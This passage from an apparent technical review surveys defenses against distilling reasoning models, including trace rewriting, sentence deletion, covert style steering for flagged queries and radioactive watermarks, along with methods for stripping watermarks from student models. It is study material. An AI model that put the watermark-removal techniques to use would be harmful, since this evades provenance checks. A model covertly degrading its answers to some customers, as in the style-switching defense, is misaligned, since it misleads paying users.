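Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the first set of altered traces, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them to alter further traces. They estimate that this model would add about 4% to the computation of a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, so PART needs far less computation than full rewriting. The table shows average student scores on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, after training on about 17,000 traces.

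| Student | Ordinary traces | PART traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 25.9 | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 42.3 | 7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.8 | 49.8 | 11.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8 | 63.7 | 6.1 points |

All the losses are smaller than 15 points, but the defense does almost no harm to the teacher, and the losses don't shrink steadily as the student grows. A distiller can still make up for them with a bigger student. The 32-billion-parameter student did better when trained on PART traces than the 14-billion-parameter one did when trained on ordinary traces. More data seems to help less. The 7-billion-parameter student reached only 43.6 with a different set of 114,000 PART traces, which is below its score with 17,000 ordinary ones.

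To find out what readers lose, the researchers asked 31 people to compare pairs of traces. Most judged the PART versions about as informative as the originals and clearly preferable to summaries. These ratings don't measure whether readers can find a mistake. A "Wait" sometimes marks where a model began rechecking its work, which someone supervising an agent might want to know.

PART is easy to detect. Words associated with self-talk made up 2.9% of the original traces and 0.4% of the altered ones, and counting them identified 88.3% of altered traces at a false positive rate of 1%. Ding and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a student trained on PART traces may show the same pattern, which would reveal its origin. But a distiller can also detect the altered traces by counting words. It would then need another model to put the conclusions back in their original places, and nobody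 has reported how well that works.

### Deleting the sentences that guide the reasoning

Hartman and colleagues delete whole sentences and leave the rest of the trace unchanged. Their method, TARS, builds on research into "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. A language model has many attention heads, components that draw information from earlier text, and some of them repeatedly focus on the same few sentences. TARS scores each sentence by how much attention these heads give it from several sentences later. It then deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, followed by plans and self-checks. It always keeps the problem statement and final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy can't fall.

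In most of the mathematics tests, deleting more sentences harmed the students more, and deleting sentences at random harmed them much less. The defense had no effect on results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, or on a weak student that had learned little even from ordinary traces.

A language model also rated how well the traces read, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Sentences deleted, at most | MATH | GSM8K |
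|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 4.68 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.16 |

GSM8K problems are easier and have shorter traces, so 20 deletions leave almost nothing to read. The teacher still scores 88.9% there because the deletions leave the answer intact. A provider would have to match the number of deletions to the length of each trace, and could not detect a mistake by checking teacher accuracy.

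Repeating questions did not help a distiller against TARS in a simulation by Hartman and colleagues. The distiller asked each question four times and kept the longest correct reply. This raised the accuracy of a student under antidistillation sampling from 7.9% to 11.0%, but left the student under TARS at 11.9%. This is probably because TARS cuts every reply by the same rule, so asking again never produces an intact one. The TARS student was still slightly more accurate because the researchers had used a milder setting. They didn't test a distiller that uses another language model to fill the gaps.

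The paper also proves a limit on how much the deletions change the distribution of the text. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most

k × m × ln(1/γ)

for k separate deletions at fixed positions, where m is the number of earlier tokens that influence the next one and γ is the smallest probability any token can have. This limit grows only in proportion to k, but it is too loose to reassure a provider. If m is 1,000 and γ is one in a million, each deletion allows a divergence of about 13,800, and a value of 10 could already permit almost perfect detection.

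### Changing the teacher itself

DOGe (defensive output generation), introduced by Li and colleagues in 2025, builds the defense into the teacher. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the provider retrains only the teacher's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. The training aims to keep the teacher's answers correct while pushing its token probabilities as far as possible from those of a proxy student. This approach resembles the nasty teacher, applied to text.

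With DOGe, the provider doesn't need to run a second model to answer customers, but it has to retrain the teacher to change the strength of the defense. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced DOGe by retraining Gemma 3 12B for 80 minutes. The retrained model generated tokens as fast as the original, but its replies averaged 1,465 tokens instead of 247, an increase that customers who pay by the token would notice. The extra text was often repetition near the end of a reply, while the beginning stayed sound. At the strongest setting that didn't wreck the teacher, a student trained on the unfiltered replies still reached 91% on GSM8K.

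Readability scores for DOGe conflict. In the evaluation by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave DOGe's traces 2.40 out of 5 overall, the lowest score of any method. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used the same judge, which gave DOGe 4.48 for coherence, higher than their own defense. The teachers and settings differed, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay suspect that the traces' fluent openings influenced the judge more than the broken endings. If so, scores from a language model are a poor guide to what customers would tolerate.

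Fang and colleagues (2026) apply a learned matrix to the teacher's logits to reduce the conditional mutual information between the input and the logits, which is what the logits reveal about the input beyond the correct answer. In the earlier example of the image classifier, two photographs of BMWs have the same label, but one may get a higher probability of "garbage truck" because of its shape. Differences like this make soft targets so instructive, and the matrix is trained to remove them. Ngo and Chattopadhyay class the method as a defense against distillers that can see logits. It is therefore an alternative to withholding log-probabilities, and is less relevant to the more common case of a distiller that has only text. Allouah and colleagues point out that neither Li and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested a distiller that adapts to the defense.

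### Changing the style for suspected distillers

All of these methods alter the text for every customer. Ngo and Chattopadhyay instead assume that a detector has already flagged certain queries as harvesting, and alter only the replies to those. They chose four styles:

- informal notes
- dense jargon
- a digression on an unrelated subject
- a false start that the model later corrects

Each request gets one of them at random, so that a distiller can't learn to reverse a single pattern.

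To produce a style, they collected 200 pairs of ordinary and styled answers and averaged the difference in the teacher's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. This gives a direction, v, scaled to length 1. While the teacher writes, the defense changes the activations x at certain layers to

x + α‖x‖v

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and α is the strength. With α at 0.05, the shift is 5% as long as the activations themselves. Preparing all four styles took under five minutes, and the shift didn't slow token generation on vLLM. It also resists instructions in the prompt. The teacher kept writing jargon even when the system prompt strictly forbade it, whereas a style requested by prompt disappeared.

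Mixing the styles evenly lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9% to 11% for three students with up to 8 billion parameters, and by 6% to 7% for Qwen3-8B, the strongest student. Digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by as much as 32% but gave the teacher its best score on GSM8K. The effect on multiple-choice questions was much smaller. After filtering out endless and unfinished replies, Ngo and Chattopadhyay found their method about as effective as antidistillation sampling and DOGe.

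The protection failed when the researchers had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite the traces plainly and remove irrelevant remarks. Students learned from the rewritten traces without difficulty, although an older paraphraser had failed at the same task. This casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' defense, since their rewritten traces are also full of jargon and they tested only a weak paraphraser. But the two cases may differ, because a rewriter can translate jargon into plain language but has to work out any missing steps for itself.

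The defense also depends on a detector that catches most harvesting. Students trained with half of the replies altered did about as well as those trained with none altered, and the harm became clear only at 75%. Customers flagged by mistake would pay for digressions and false starts without knowing why, because the method is meant to be covert. Stronger settings can also make the answers wrong. In one example, the teacher rounded an intermediate figure and gave $9.96 instead of $10.

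### Students that choose what to learn from

Most of these experiments assume that the student gives every trace equal weight. Allouah and colleagues dropped this assumption with the reweighting student described earlier, which recovered much of the accuracy that antidistillation sampling had taken away. Their defense in reply, Product-of-Experts, comes from the same analysis. They treat distillation as a game in which the provider chooses how to alter its text and the distiller chooses which of the released traces to emphasize. Both have a limit on how far they can depart from what they are given. If v is the value of a trace to the student, the best choices are

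distiller's weight ∝ exp(η × v)

provider's new probability ∝ ordinary probability × exp(−λ × v)

where η and λ set how strongly each side reacts. With η at 1, a trace with a value of 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a trace with a value of −1.

Each way of measuring v leads to a different defense. Measuring it by the gradient leads to antidistillation sampling. Another measure, which takes less compute, is the teacher's log-probability for a trace minus the proxy's. Putting this difference into the provider's formula gives the Product-of-Experts rule described earlier, which avoids text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

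Allouah and colleagues describe the recovery they measured as a lower bound, because their distiller made no extra queries and did not clean the traces. Reweighting works only if some traces are better than others, so a defense that treats all traces alike, as PART and TARS do, may leave the distiller less to choose from. Switching between styles could be more vulnerable to reweighting, since the four styles differ in how much harm they do. Ding, Hartman, Ngo and their colleagues did not test a student that reweights traces.

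### Scale and further training

The remaining differences between the methods concern who receives altered text, what might reveal the alteration, and how large a student researchers have tried.

| Defense | Who gets altered text | Possible signs of alteration | Largest student tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace rewriting | Every customer | Dense technical vocabulary | 8 billion parameters |
| PART | Every customer | No self-talk, conclusions before steps | 32 billion |
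| TARS | Every customer | Short traces with missing steps | 3 billion |
| DOGe | Every customer | Repetition and stray words | 8 billion |
| Style switching | Flagged queries | Digressions and false starts | 8 billion |

These students are all much smaller than a model that a rival laboratory would train. What a student can already do may matter more than its size. A strong model can recognize a skipped step and fill it in, and Qwen3-8B lost the least from style switching on GSM8K. However, Ma and colleagues found that their rewritten traces also harmed two stronger students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

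The published tests of trace rewriting, PART, TARS and style switching all stop after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might undo PART. A student that writes its conclusions before working them out will often be wrong. Attempts that happen to put the working first are more likely to succeed and earn a reward, so training would favor the normal order. Students trained on traces without self-checks might recover more slowly, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a student sometimes does already. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test both predictions.

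Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics, where a provider can obscure the steps and leave a short answer untouched. Programming is harder to protect because the customer needs the code itself. Ding and colleagues lowered student models' scores on a programming benchmark by 2 to 12 points, but Jiang's student model lost no programming performance even when trained without any reasoning. Agents that write software are also among the products that distillers most want to copy.

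## Watermarks that carry over into a student

Ma and colleagues' x137 mark relies on one conspicuous phrase. A statistical watermark instead slightly biases thousands of word choices, so no single sentence looks odd. The bias follows a rule that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce. Researchers designed these watermarks to identify AI-written text, and later found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up part of the bias.

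The idea of tracing data through a trained model comes from computer vision. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, credits it to Sablayrolles and colleagues, who put invisible marks on images in 2020. The marks left a statistical trace in models trained on the images, even when only 1% of the images were marked, and data that leaves such a trace is called radioactive.

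### Green and red lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the text watermark on which most later work builds. Before the model chooses a token, the provider's software computes a hash from a secret key and the preceding token or tokens (the window). The hash seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The same key and window always give the same split, so the provider can rebuild the lists later using only the text and the key.

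In the strictest version, the model may choose only green tokens. This ruins any passage with only one right continuation, because "Obama" will sometimes be on the red list after "Barack". The usual version adds a constant δ (delta, unrelated to the margin used earlier) to the logit of every green token, which multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ before the softmax rescales the total to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The afternoon was cold and", and only "cloudy" is green.

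| Next token | List | No watermark | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray | red | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| cloudy | green | 35% | 59% | 80% |
| windy | red | 25% | 16% | 8% |

A reader would accept any of these words, so the watermark does little harm here. It also has little effect where the model is almost certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is red, a δ of 2 lowers it only to 99.3%, even if every other token is green. The risky cases are in between. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" had a probability of 11.4%. If it were the only green token, a δ of 2 would raise that to 48.8%, making "Sydney" as likely as "Canberra".

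To check a text, the provider counts its green tokens. Ordinary text of T tokens should contain about γT of them, and the z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts exceed. With γ at 0.5, a 200-token text needs about 128 green tokens to cross it. With δ at 2, 98.4% of their watermarked texts crossed it. Most of the failures were texts where the model had few choices, such as passages it had memorized.

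### Why a student absorbs the bias

If a watermark raises the probability that the teacher writes "cloudy" after "cold and" from 35% to 80%, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs teaches the student to write it 80% of the time too. This happens even if the student has no access to the key and its developer doesn't know that the watermark exists.

However, the student has to learn the bias for each window separately, because the hash makes their lists unrelated. After "damp and", for example, the lists are different, and "cloudy" may be red. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible one-token windows and 2.5 billion two-token windows. A training set of 14 million tokens can contain fewer than 1% of the two-token windows, though common ones such as "of the" will appear thousands of times. The residue in a student is therefore strong after some windows and absent after most,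 and a detector has to check the tokens that follow the windows where it is strong.

### How much marked data is enough

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured the traces that watermarked training text leaves in language models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. The teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, generated 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, using a watermark with γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a two-token window. They fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% watermarked data.

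The results depend on what the provider can examine. If it has the student's weights, it can feed marked text through the student and check at each position whether the student's prediction is green. This recreates the windows the student trained on. With only API access, it has to prompt the student, collect answers, and score the tokens that follow windows likely to have been in the training data. A record of the replies the provider sold to the distiller also helps greatly. The p-value in the table is the probability that a student that never trained on marked text would produce a result at least this strong.

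| Access to the student | Provider has the training texts | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| API | yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | no | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Weights | no | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| API | no | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the most realistic case for a rival that sells a closed model and collected the teacher's replies through accounts the provider can't identify. Even in that case, 1.4 million marked tokens were enough. But a laboratory that mixes the replies into a much larger training set could easily bring their share below 10%.

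A provider's record of its replies is useful even if the student trained on few of them. In a test where 5% of the student's training data was marked and the tester had access to its weights, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when only one in a thousand recorded replies had been used in training, and below 10⁻³⁰ when one in ten had. A provider that can narrow its suspicions to a group of accounts therefore gets a much more sensitive test.

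Sander and colleagues also found that the test can wrongly flag a student that copies a green phrase from its prompt, because it counts the provider's own watermark as evidence that the student was trained on marked data. In the API setting, students that had not been trained on marked data got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The test can avoid this error by counting each combination of window and token once and skipping windows that already appeared in the prompt. With these rules, the average p-value for such students was 0.42 with API access and 0.46 with access to the weights, close to the expected 0.5.

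The watermark is easier to detect in a student that was trained more aggressively. When every training text was marked, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Fine-tuning with Q-LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, gave a weaker result of 10⁻¹¹. Detection also depends on the language of the test. In a separate experiment, students trained on marked English text gave p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰ when tested in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages, which share few windows with the training data.

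### Which watermarks a student can learn

Window length has the largest effect. Sander and colleagues compared windows of one, two and four tokens in the API setting, again with every training text marked. The watermark was about equally easy to detect in the teacher's text at all three lengths, but the p-value for the student rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one token to 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four.

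Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with a different measure in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked texts written by the same model, then tested how often a single 200-token text from the student would pass the detector. The table gives median p-values. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts the teacher's text, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. With a window of zero tokens, the green list never changes.

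| Window | δ | p-value, teacher's text | p-value, student's text | Perplexity, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 17.5 |
| 1 token | 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.5 |
| 2 tokens | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 16.8 |
| 0 tokens | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 13.0 |
| 1 token | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 12.7 |
| No watermark | – | – | 0.5 | 11.8 |

The student's text carried the mark as strongly as the teacher's with a fixed list, but the mark barely showed with a two-token window. Gu and colleagues conclude that such marks can be learned but take more data. When they trained another student, which learned from the teacher's full probabilities, for five times as long, its p-value for the two-token window fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

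A provider can detect a watermark that is weak in each text by combining the evidence from as many texts as the student will generate. A p-value of 0.1 for one text corresponds to a z-score of about 1.28. If 25 independent texts all had that score, the combined z-score would be five times as high, or 6.4, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. This is why Sander and colleagues easily detected a two-token watermark by scoring hundreds of thousands of tokens, while Gu and colleagues found it barely detectable in a single text.

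The table also shows that a δ of 2 raised perplexity by more than 40%, while a δ of 1 raised it by around 10% but left a far weaker mark. Short windows produce a fixed or rarely changing list, which is easy for a student to learn but also easier for an outsider to discover and then remove or forge.

### A test with a guaranteed error rate

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test for a suspected student. The provider prepares n pieces of text, called contexts, each ending in a different window. For each context, the provider rebuilds the green list and measures how likely the student is to continue with a green token.

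If the student's weights are public, the provider runs the student on each context and adds up the probabilities of the green tokens. The green share g is the average of these sums over the n contexts. If the student is available only through an API, the provider samples one token after each context, and g is the fraction of sampled tokens that are green. If the teacher and student tokenize text differently, the provider ends contexts only where both tokenizations have a token boundary.

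A student that never trained on the marked text has no connection to the key, so its g should be close to γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, the chance that such a student reaches g or more is at most

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

The table applies this with γ at 0.25.

| Green share g | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
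|---|---|---|
| 25.5% | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 26% | 0.135 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 27% | 0.0003 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |

An excess of one percentage point in green tokens is weak evidence of a watermark over 10,000 contexts but overwhelming evidence over 100,000. The number of contexts needed for a given level of confidence is inversely proportional to the square of the excess, so a watermark half as strong needs four times as many.

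The bound is conservative. For a green share of 26% and 10,000 contexts, it gives a p-value of 0.135, while the z-score of 2.3 would give about 0.01. This makes the bound less sensitive, but it relies on no approximation and covers both kinds of access. When Xu and colleagues checked it on 100 students trained on unmarked replies, the false alarm rate never exceeded the calculated p-value.

The test takes much less work with access to the student's weights. One pass of the student over a long text gives its predictions at every position, so a few hundred texts can supply 100,000 contexts. Through an API, each context takes a separate call, and the API must allow prefill, which lets the tester make the student continue from the middle of a passage. A rival that has removed prefill would block this form of the test, but the provider could still score the student's ordinary answers, as Sander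 and colleagues did.

### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The green-list watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, regardless of how much a student would learn from it. Xu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind antidistillation sampling, use that method's mathematics in antidistillation fingerprinting. Their method favors tokens that would make a proxy more likely to write green tokens in future, whereas antidistillation sampling favors tokens that would raise the proxy's loss on some task.

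Let q_t be the proxy's probability for token t, and S the green list at the current position. The quantity to increase is the proxy's total probability of choosing a green token:

L = Σ q_t, summed over the tokens in S

The derivation first finds how L changes when the logit of token t rises slightly. Differentiating the softmax gives

r_t = q_t(I[t in S] − L)

where I[t in S] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Next comes the effect of training on token t. One training step pushes the logit of t up by an amount proportional to 1 − q_t, and pushes every other logit i down in proportion to q_i. Multiplying each push by the matching r and adding the results gives the change in L:

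r_t − Σ qᵢrᵢ

The sum is the same whichever token the teacher writes, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the softmax. It can therefore be dropped, which leaves the perturbation

Δ_t = q_t(I[t in S] − L)

This assumes that training moves each logit equally easily and without affecting the others. Xu and colleagues prove that the assumption is exactly true if only the proxy's last layer is trainable, and use it as an approximation otherwise.

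Suppose the proxy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third are green, so L is 0.7. The last two columns compare the new method with an ordinary watermark set to produce the same share of green tokens. For these columns, suppose also that the teacher's own probabilities equal the proxy's and that the teacher adds 5 × Δ_t to its logits.

| Token | List | q_t | Δ_t | Fingerprinting | Ordinary watermark |
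|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | green | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 | 74% | 66% |
| second | red | 0.3 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21 | 7% | 7% |
| third | green | 0.2 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06 | 19% | 27% |

Both methods raise the green share from 70% to 93%, but fingerprinting does so mainly by boosting the token that was already the most likely. A strange token with a q_t near zero gets almost no boost even if it is green, whereas the ordinary watermark multiplies every green token's probability by the same factor. This probably explains why Xu and colleagues found fingerprinted text more coherent and less repetitive than watermarked text at similar teacher accuracy.

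The multiplier of 5 is far below those in the experiments. At 64, the mildest setting for which Xu and colleagues give examples, the first token's probability would rise above 99%.

### What fingerprinting achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K mathematics problems, OASST1 conversations, and short programming tasks from MBPP. The teachers had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies and students had 3 billion. In the main tests, the provider didn't have the student's training texts.

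At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, fingerprinting gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. Under the formula for p, if both tests used the same number of contexts, the excess of green tokens was only about 1.4 times as large with fingerprinting. Fingerprinting also gave a better balance between detection and quality on the other two datasets, where quality was measured by the probability of the conversations under the ordinary teacher and by how many of the programs passed their tests. When the provider did have the training texts, the two methods were about equally good on MBPP.

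Fingerprinting's advantage is clearer in the number of students caught. In the hardest setting, with API access, unknown training texts and a student from a different family than the proxy, the researchers trained 100 students on replies marked by each method and 100 on unmarked replies. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, fingerprinting caught 55% of the students trained on its replies, and the ordinary watermark caught 24%.

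Both methods greatly reduced the teacher's accuracy. It was 67% with fingerprinting and 66% with the ordinary watermark, while the same teacher scored about 90% on GSM8K without a defense in Savani and colleagues' experiments. Few customers would accept that loss. Xu and colleagues expect a provider to mark only traffic that it already suspects of harvesting. A distiller's training set would then mix marked and unmarked replies, and the mark weakens as the marked share falls. Fingerprinting remained more detectable than the ordinary watermark at most shares, but neither was very detectable when the share was very small.

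These p-values are far weaker evidence than those of Sander and colleagues, who trained whole models for three rounds on 14 million tokens. Xu and colleagues trained their GSM8K students for one round on answers to 7,473 problems, adjusting only added weights. Answers to math problems also allow less choice of words than answers to general instructions. A real distiller who trained on millions of replies would leave more of the watermark for the provider to detect.

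The method adds a moderate amount of computation. According to Xu and colleagues, it takes one extra forward pass of the proxy per token, compared with two for antidistillation sampling. Based on parameter count, their 3-billion-parameter proxy would add about 40% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. An ordinary watermark needs only the hash and a change to the logits.

### Marks tied to something other than the last few words

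Two 2026 papers extend radioactivity to other kinds of copying. *WoE Wrote It?* covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many specialized parts, called experts. Its watermark protects owners whose weights have been stolen, and its preference for green tokens depends on which experts the text activates. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has no experts, on 40,000 passages from each of two marked teachers. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of unmarked teachers. That false positive rate would be too high for judging a single text, but a provider can collect hundreds from the same student.

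*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers a distiller that uses the teacher only to score a student's answers and never trains on the teacher's words. OpenAI counts this as distillation. The numerical scores alone transferred a watermark to the student. The watermark appeared in the form of the student's answers and in its choice of solution strategy, and also on data outside the set used to plant it.

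### Watermarks already in use

The watermarks that providers have deployed belong to a different family, which aims to leave the quality of the text untouched. These schemes replace the random number that normally settles each choice of token with one computed from the key and the preceding tokens. In the simplest, Gumbel-max, proposed by Scott Aaronson, every token t gets a keyed number R between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the highest value of

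R^(1/p_t)

where p_t is the token's probability. Take probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and keyed numbers of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The results are 0.36, 0.70 and 0.03, so the model writes the second token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. With one fixed key, though, the same window always favors the same tokens, and a student can learn this.

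SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind, draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament in which keyed numbers decide each match. This keeps some variety in the replies, whereas plain Gumbel-max always gives the same reply to the same prompt and can fall into loops. In Gu and colleagues' tests with a two-token window, 34% of the three-token sequences in Gumbel-max output were repeats, compared with 3% in ordinary text.

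Two papers found that SynthID-Text carries over into students. In *TextSeal* (2026), a Meta paper that introduces another watermark of this family, Sander, Chang and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model into Qwen2.5-3B. They used about 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions per watermark and a three-token window. SynthID-Text, Gumbel-max and TextSeal all carried over, with p-values far below the usual thresholds. The student trained on SynthID-Text solutions scored 75.2% on GSM8K, and one trained on unmarked solutions scored 75.5%, so the student's developer would not notice the watermark from its performance. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) also detected SynthID-Text in a Llama-3.2-1B student, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶³.

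In the Meta experiment, the researchers had the student's weights and fed the student the exact solutions it had trained on, which made detection easier. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well SynthID-Text would work against a closed model with unknown training data. In that setting, Xu and colleagues detected only a quarter of the copies using an ordinary watermark.

Watermarking has little effect on customers. Sander and colleagues found that SynthID-Text increased generation time by 0.4% to 1.1% and TextSeal by at most 0.3%. In 6,000 comparisons of answers with and without TextSeal, human raters preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no preference in the rest. TextSeal lowered scores on programming tests by 1 to 2 points, mostly because programs were missing a line they needed in order to run.

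Providers have adopted these watermarks to label AI-generated text, and tracing copies would be a side benefit. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models released in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 carry the watermark from launch. Google had already added SynthID-Text to the Gemini app and website. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, found no reliable evidence of a watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API, which a distiller would be more likely to use.

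None of the experiments on students used text from Gemini or Claude with the provider's own key and settings, and neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test. The result could depend on those settings, such as how many preceding tokens the watermark hashes. Anthropic describes its hash as covering "a few words that come before", and in the 2024 radioactivity experiments a window of four tokens was enough to make the mark nearly undetectable in students. Anthropic also says that code generally carries less of the watermark, because changing one token often breaks a program. A student trained mainly on Claude's code would therefore inherit a weaker mark than one trained on its essays.

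## Removing and forging watermarks, and what a match proves

A distiller who expects the teacher's text to carry a watermark may try to learn the teacher's skills without picking up the watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Leyi Pan, Aiwei Liu and colleagues tested whether this works. Their teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, generated 200,000 questions and answers with either a green-list watermark or SynthID-Text, and their main student was Llama-7b. They assumed the distiller had no secret key and no detector.

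They compared three countermeasures:

- In ordinary paraphrasing, another model rewords the training text, which replaces many of the marked word choices.
- In targeted paraphrasing, the distiller also estimates the watermark's bias and makes the paraphraser lean against it.
- Neutralization leaves the training text alone and subtracts the estimated bias from the trained student's logits whenever it writes.

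One can estimate the bias by averaging over many contexts that contain the same window. The watermark favors the same words after that window in every context, but the effect of what the student learned about a subject varies with the wider context, so averaging cancels most of it.

The table gives median p-values for the student's text. A high value means no evidence of the mark.

| Watermark and window | Tokens tested | No watermark | No removal | Ordinary paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Neutralization |
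|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, 0 tokens | 3,000 | 0.60 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, 1 token | 30,000 | 0.36 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, 2 tokens | 1 million | 0.48 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, 1 token | 30,000 | 0.31 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

With a two-token window, SynthID-Text left no detectable trace in a million tokens of the student's text, so the distiller had nothing to remove.

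Neutralization seems to leave a weak mark, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it and targeted paraphrasing both eliminate the mark. With the one-token green list, the neutralized student's p-value was 0.099 on 10,000 tokens, 0.034 on 20,000 and 0.012 on 30,000. The matching z-scores, 1.29, 1.83 and 2.24, grow with the square root of the amount of text, as they would if a weak mark remained. At that rate, 200,000 tokens would give a z-score of 5.8 and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. A provider could buy that much text from a rival's API for a few dollars.

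### What removal costs the distiller

Paraphrasing reduced the student's quality the most and took the most computing time. The next table shows results for the one-token window on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers with a maximum score of 10. The student scored 2.64 before distillation. The times are averages across watermark settings on eight Nvidia H800 processors.

| Removal method | Score, green list | Score, SynthID-Text | Preparation time |
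|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 4.24 | – |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 3.40 | 3.05 | 31.8 hours |
| Targeted paraphrase | 2.94 | 2.84 | 37.1 hours |
| Neutralization | 4.02 | 4.12 | 3.6 hours |

With the green-list watermark, a student trained on ordinary paraphrases of the teacher's answers kept 56% of the improvement from distillation, and one trained on targeted paraphrases kept 22%. Dipper, the 2023 paraphrasing model used in these tests, probably wrote worse answers than the teacher, so a stronger model might preserve more of the improvement.

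Neutralization kept nearly all the improvement, but it added about 0.007 seconds per token, or 3.4 seconds to a 500-token reply. It also leaves the student's weights unchanged, so if a distiller published them, anyone could run the student without the correction, and its outputs would carry the watermark.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, tried to avoid both problems by training a new student. They used the same teacher, but only 32,000 questions and answers. They first trained one student on the marked text and another on a paraphrase of it. They then used the differences between the two students to generate text with a weaker mark, and trained the new student on that text. The table gives median p-values for single texts of up to 512 tokens from a Llama-3.2-1B student.

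| Watermark | Original model | No removal | Ordinary paraphrase | Neutralization | New student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, 1-token window | 0.59 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.008 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 |
| Fixed green list | 0.13 | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | not tested | 0.011 |
| SynthID-Text, shorter window | 0.30 | 0.0008 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.008 |

The new student did best against the green lists, but neutralization worked better against SynthID-Text. Neutralization also did far worse against the one-token green list than in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. The smaller training set may partly explain this, because it gives a distiller less text to estimate the bias from.

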